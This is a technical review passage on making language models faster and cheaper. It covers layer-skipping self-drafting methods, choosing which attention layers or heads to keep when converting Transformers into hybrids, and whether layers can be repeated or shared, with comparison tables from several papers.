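None of the main self-drafting methods chooses layers by perplexity. *Draft & Verify*, the first to skip intermediate layers without training, uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the set of skipped layers that minimises the measured time per accepted token. The chosen set then stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues explain that maximising acceptance alone would lead to skipping no layers, because every token drafted by the full model would be accepted. The method made LLaMA-2 models up to 1.99 times as fast.

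That search is slow, and the best set may differ between tasks, so later methods adapt the set while the model is running. *SWIFT* (2024) searches for a layer set during generation. *KNN-SSD* (2025) picks one with a nearest-neighbour search. *CLaSp* (2025) searches again before each drafting step for the set that best reproduces the full model's final hidden vector on recent text. *ConfLayers* (2026) starts from uniform skipping and uses the confidence of each layer's predictions to propose better sets. In one run with LLaMA-2-13B on GSM8K, seven rounds of search raised the average number of accepted tokens from 1.42 to 9.13.

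*KnapSpec* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason that comparing hidden vectors can work. If the draft's final vector has the same length as the full model's and points in nearly the same direction, both give the same top token. How close the directions need to be depends on the full model's margin between its first and second choices. As with divergence, high enough similarity guarantees a match, but the top tokens can still match when similarity is low.

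Their method treats each attention and feed-forward block as an item with a value, its similarity to the full model, and a cost, its running time. It finds good sets for many time budgets, estimates acceptance for each from recent tokens, and picks the set with the most expected tokens per second. Two of their tests compare it with other methods that need no training, under greedy decoding:

| Method | Qwen3-32B, competition mathematics: acceptance | Speedup | Llama-3.1-70B, summarising reports: acceptance | Speedup |
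|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEL | 0% | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0.87 |
| SWIFT | 84.6% | 1.23 | 91.6% | 1.33 |
| CLaSp | 96.1% | 1.30 | 93.4% | 1.22 |
| KnapSpec | 93.5% | 1.43 | 94.4% | 1.47 |

CLaSp had the highest acceptance on mathematics but not the highest speed. Across configurations of Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance correlated with measured speed at 0.538, while the estimate of tokens per unit of time correlated with it at 0.837. Even a perplexity ratio that predicted acceptance perfectly would therefore leave much of the variation in speed unexplained.

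DEL failed because it drafts from the early layers alone, which works only in models trained for it. *LayerSkip* (2024) trains a model to make usable predictions at any depth. Borobia and colleagues use the name LayerSkip for a different method, which uniformly skips a third of the layers. Their attempt to draft with the first half of Qwen was closer to the original idea, but without that training, none of the drafted tokens were accepted.

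As texts get longer, KnapSpec skips more attention blocks than feed-forward blocks, because attention takes more time with every added token. This supports the idea behind the attention-off draft, though KnapSpec skips only the blocks its search finds expendable. RAD, another method for hybrids, uses self-drafting to find attention layers the model doesn't need.

Rejected draft tokens are also harder to undo in a hybrid, a practical difficulty that perplexity doesn't measure. A Transformer can delete the stored data for rejected tokens, but a linear-attention or state-space layer has already mixed them into its running summary and can't remove them the same way. *SpecLA* (2026) deals with this by keeping the tentative updates separate from the permanent state until the check is complete.

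The running summary can also help with drafting. In *ReaDy*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate drafter that reads the full hybrid model's summaries for extra context. On Qwen3.8-27B, the drafter made generation 3.16 times as fast on average across seven benchmarks.

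## Choosing which attention layers and heads to keep in a hybrid model

Converting a trained Transformer into a hybrid takes far less compute than training a hybrid from scratch. An engineer keeps softmax attention in a few layers, puts linear attention or a state-space block in the others, and distils the original model into the result. The hybrid mainly saves memory, because softmax attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token.

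The attention worth keeping in a hybrid model does what a replacement layer can't learn to do, chiefly finding exact words or numbers far back in the text. A replacement layer tends to lose these details because it keeps only a fixed-size summary of earlier text. The perplexity ratio is an imperfect guide to which attention layers to keep, because it measures the effect of removing attention without replacing it, and a replacement can learn much of what the old layer did.

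### Retrieval without attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested how much three trained hybrid models depend on attention to retrieve information from a prompt. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in essay text of up to 4,096 tokens, and asked RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find it. With every attention head zeroed, all three models scored 0 per cent over 100 prompts. Repeating the text and question, which can help state-space models, made no difference.

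They then kept a few heads in each layer, choosing those whose attention was concentrated on the fewest tokens. Jamba's retrieval was still nearly perfect with 5 of 32 heads per layer, about 15 per cent. It is unclear how close this is to the point of failure, because the paper reports that Jamba collapses at six heads in one passage and at four in another. RecurrentGemma-2B was more fragile, and its accuracy dropped to 20 per cent when the researchers removed any heads while it processed the prompt.

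Michalak and Abreu ran broader tests only on Jamba. Keeping five heads per layer lowered its MMLU score by six points, while removing all attention lowered it by about 42. On GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tests, keeping five heads per layer lowered the score by 9.1 points, more than the 6.6 points lost by removing all attention. They take this as a sign that their rule kept some of the wrong heads.

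The paper also reports that the five-head version preserved 84 per cent of MMLU performance, which is hard to reconcile with a six-point fall. If six points were 16 per cent of the original score, that score would be about 38, and a model that scored 38 could not have lost 42 points. The figures roughly agree if the 84 per cent refers to the margin above random guessing.

Michalak and Abreu did not measure perplexity. Switching off all attention would probably have raised it clearly, as it did in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, but the average over all tokens wouldn't have shown that the model had lost retrieval completely while keeping most of its GLUE score. A smaller removal could break retrieval and barely raise the average, because few tokens depend on retrieval. Measuring the rise in loss only on the hidden sentence, placed after the question as the correct answer, would avoid this problem.

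*Hymba* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provided earlier evidence that a component's importance varies by task. It describes a family of small parallel hybrids in which a learned scale multiplies each branch's output. Setting one scale to zero removes the attention or state-space heads from a single layer. Removing a layer's state-space heads lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 per cent across layers and tasks, and removing its attention heads lowered it by 0.46 per cent. Removing the first layer's state-space heads had a much larger effect, reducing HellaSwag accuracy to the level of guessing. In other layers, the relative importance of the two kinds of head changed from task to task. Some of those changes may be noise, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

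### Ten heads out of 512

If only a few heads do the retrieving, a conversion could keep those heads and replace all the others. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, did this in three steps:

1. Zero each attention head of the original model in turn and measure its accuracy on a synthetic lookup task, in which the model has to return the value paired with a given key.

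2. Keep the heads whose removal does the most damage, and replace the rest with state-space heads.

3. Distil the original model into the hybrid, using 12 billion tokens in all.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B, in per cent, show that it needed little attention. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages. The second column gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense as a share of the original model's.

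| Heads kept | Knowledge tests | MMLU | GSM8K | LAMBADA | SWDE | Synthetic lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| All 512 (original) | 100 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 60.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

With ten heads, or 2 per cent of the total, the hybrid reached 95 per cent of the original's average on the five tests in the right-hand columns, up from 49 per cent with none. One of those five is the lookup task used to choose the heads. Excluding that task, the share still rises substantially, from 66 to 93 per cent.

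Perplexity followed the same pattern. Bick and colleagues tracked it over the first 5,000 training steps of hybrids with different numbers of heads. The first ten heads reduced it the most, and adding more beyond 10 to 20 made little further difference.

Perplexity and behaviour agree here because the hybrids differ almost only in retrieval. They share the same feed-forward blocks and training, and their knowledge scores hardly change as heads are added, so a difference in perplexity has few other possible sources. Training had also begun to repair the mismatch that can dominate a ratio measured right after a removal. Bick and colleagues infer from the benchmarks that perplexity improves mostly on tokens that need a lookup. Splitting the loss by token type would test this directly.

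The lookup task set the order in which heads were added, so the agreement doesn't show that perplexity would have picked the same ones. Two useful controls are missing: a version with ten random heads, and one with the ten heads whose removal raised perplexity most. When whole layers are kept, their placement matters. Keeping layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 preserved 98.3 per cent of the retrieval average, while keeping layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 preserved 89.3 per cent, although both choices retain 128 heads.

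At 4,096 tokens, the ten-head hybrid needs 11 MB for its stored context, against 134 MB for the original. But the 11 MB figure depends on shrinking the state-space summaries to one-eighth of their usual size, which lowered the retrieval share from 95.8 to 90.0 per cent in a hybrid with 20 attention heads.

Retrieval still depended partly on the state-space heads. In the 20-head hybrid, removing one particular state-space head cut lookup accuracy to 1.6 per cent. So Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention may not hold for converted models.

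### Choosing layers by perplexity

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) most directly tested perplexity as a way to choose which layers keep attention, in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*. They bypassed the attention block in each layer of two 3-billion-parameter models, leaving the feed-forward block running, and ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose. They then kept attention in the layers where it rose most, converted the others to linear attention and distilled the result.

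Their own method works in the opposite direction, starting by converting every layer to linear attention and training the resulting model by distillation. It then restores softmax attention in one layer, trains briefly again and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. It repeats this for every layer and keeps softmax attention in the layers whose restoration gave the lowest divergence.

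The next table shows RULER scores for hybrids that keep a quarter of the attention layers. RULER is a set of long-context tests that depend heavily on retrieval. All the hybrids had the same kind of linear attention and the same final training.

| Attention layers chosen by | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all layers kept | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| No layers kept | 4.3 | 12.4 |
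| Perplexity after bypassing | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Even spacing | 46.1 | 69.0 |
| Lookup accuracy after bypassing | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Divergence after converting from softmax to linear | 49.5 | 82.6 |
| Divergence after restoring softmax | 75.4 | 86.3 |

Choosing layers by perplexity worked better than spacing them evenly in Llama here, but much worse in Qwen. Li and colleagues also tried keeping other shares of the attention layers and tested two more sizes of Qwen. In ten of the twelve comparisons, choosing by perplexity did worse than even spacing, which requires no measurement.

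The perplexity ranking had almost nothing in common with the restoring method's ranking, which worked. In Qwen, the top nine layers by perplexity were 0, 1, 27 and 30 to 35, while the restoring method selected 5, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 25, 32 and 33. The two sets share only two layers, about as many as expected by chance, and perplexity ranked layers 21, 19 and 17 last. The rank correlation between the two methods, calculated from the published orders, is −0.24 in Qwen and −0.06 in Llama.

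There are two likely reasons. First, bypassing a layer measures the effect of losing its attention entirely, rather than of replacing it with a trained substitute. Removing the first layers raises perplexity a lot, but linear attention may perform most of their function well. Second, all the other softmax layers are still present during the ablation and can compensate for the missing one, whereas most of them are gone in the finished hybrid.

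The method in the sixth row of the table helps to separate these explanations. It starts from the original model and converts the least important layers to linear attention, with brief training, so it measures the effect of a substitution while most of the other softmax layers remain. In Qwen, it scored 31.6 points higher than the perplexity ranking. In Llama, it scored no higher, and only the restoring method gave a large gain. Measuring a trained substitute therefore seems to matter most in Qwen, and the state of the surrounding layers in Llama. However, these methods also use divergence instead of perplexity, which may explain part of the differences.

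Hybrids with a single softmax layer came close to the original model on tests of everyday reasoning, so an engineer who used only those tests could not tell a bad choice of layers from the best one.

### Scoring all the layers together

The restoring method still scores each layer separately. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, instead give every layer both kinds of attention and mix their outputs with a gate α between 0 and 1:

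output = α × (softmax output) + (1 − α) × (linear output)

Training changes only the gates and leaves all the model's weights frozen. The training objective keeps the internal vectors close to the original model's and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the gates, which pushes each layer towards linear attention unless softmax makes a real difference. The layers with the largest gates keep softmax. Each training document has ten long strings of random words hidden in it, and the model has to repeat them at the end.

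For Qwen3-1.7B, this took 2.1 GPU hours, against 1,072 for the restoring method. Lan and colleagues compared the methods on three tests of extracting facts from text, using three kinds of linear attention:

| Layers chosen by | Lightning Attention | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 58.1 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| Restoring one layer at a time | 54.5 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
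| Trained gates | 68.1 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

The restoring method beat even spacing only with Gated DeltaNet, the kind that Li and colleagues used in their main tests. In a smaller Qwen model, it beat even spacing with all three kinds, so it can help with the others, but not dependably. The trained gates also did worse than even spacing on one retrieval test at 32,000 tokens. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, they scored 70.2 per cent, compared with 73.6 for even spacing and 94.8 for a rival method.

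Lan and colleagues also trained the gates of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the ordinary language-modelling loss on general text. The resulting hybrids scored 57.2 and 61.6 on RULER with two kinds of linear attention, compared with 59.0 and 64.7 when retrieval text guided the gates. Both ways of training the gates beat the restoring method.

Loss on ordinary text can therefore help decide which attention to keep, provided trained substitutes are in place and the method considers all the layers at once. The perplexity ranking probably performed poorly more because it deletes layers one at a time than because it uses ordinary text.

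### Layers that a draft can skip

Self-drafting is another way to score whole sets of layers. In *RAD*, Hoshino, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct draft for itself with some attention layers skipped. They searched for the set of skipped layers that gave the most tokens per second when the model summarised passages from ten books. After 2,000 trials, the best set contained eight of the 28 attention layers.

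Hoshino and colleagues replaced those eight with state-space blocks and trained only the new blocks to match the original model. Each block starts with an output of zero, so training begins from exactly the model that an ablation of those attention layers would produce. As a control, they searched for a set of eight that made drafting as slow as possible:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | LongBench | Finding a number in 64,000 words |
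|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3 | 56.3 | | |
| Best set for drafting replaced | 58.3 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 99.7 |
| Worst set for drafting replaced | 55.9 | 55.5 | 41.1 | 97.0 |

LongBench is a collection of long-document tasks. The best set did better than the worst on every test and had a lower training loss. But even the worst set stayed within a point of the original on GSM8K, so distillation can largely make up for a poor choice. Because the control compares only the best and worst sets, it doesn't show how much the search gains over even spacing, or whether ranking the sets by perplexity before training would have worked as well.

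A more striking result is weaker evidence about selection, because the two models compared also differ in their teachers and in how their new blocks were initialised. With half the attention layers replaced by Mamba2 blocks, Hoshino and colleagues' model scored 71.3 per cent on GSM8K, while a public model with evenly spaced replacements scored 46.2, despite learning from a much larger teacher. With Mamba, an older kind of state-space block, the advantage was only 1.1 points, and their model was much worse at finding a hidden number, scoring 42 per cent against 70.7.

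### Repeating and sharing layers

A model can also reuse a trained layer by running it twice on each token. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that the redundancy that makes a middle layer safe to delete also makes it safe to repeat. If this were right, a low perplexity ratio would identify the layers to repeat.

The argument works when a layer changes the stream very little. If the layer adds *F*(*h*) to the stream *h*, its normal output is *h*′ = *h* + *F*(*h*). Deleting the layer leaves *h*, and running it twice gives *h*′ + *F*(*h*′). If *F* is always small, these vectors are close together and neither change does much harm. But a layer can be harmful to delete and harmless to repeat. For example, if it sets one number *h* in the stream to a fixed value *c*, then *F*(*h*) = *c* − *h*. The number is already *c* after the first pass, so a second pass adds nothing. Deleting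 a layer with little harm doesn't guarantee that repeating it is safe either, since later layers may be able to compensate for a missing contribution but not for a doubled one.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simply repeating blocks made models steadily worse, which is consistent with pushing the residual stream outside its normal range. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) trained Qwen models with added loops and compared each with the same model trained without a loop. Repeating *m* of a model's *N* layers multiplies the work per token by about (*N* + *m*)/*N*, so they also compared each looped model with the best unlooped use of the same compute. Only the 0.8-billion-parameter looped model beat both. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop gave no improvement over the same training without it.

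None of these three papers is known to have tested whether the increase in perplexity from deleting a layer predicts the increase from repeating it. For a 32-layer model, the test would take 65 runs over a short text: one with the model intact, 32 that each skip a different layer, and 32 that each run a different layer twice.

Neighbouring layers in *Hymba* share keys and values, which made a small trial model 1.15 times as fast. Its average on everyday reasoning tests rose by 0.6 points, and its average on retrieval tests fell by 0.75. Dong and colleagues trained that model with sharing from the start, so the result doesn't show which layers of a finished model could share. To test this, an engineer could give each layer its neighbour's keys and values and measure the rise in loss. This would be a more relevant ablation than removing the layer's attention, because it tests the change the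 engineer intends to make.
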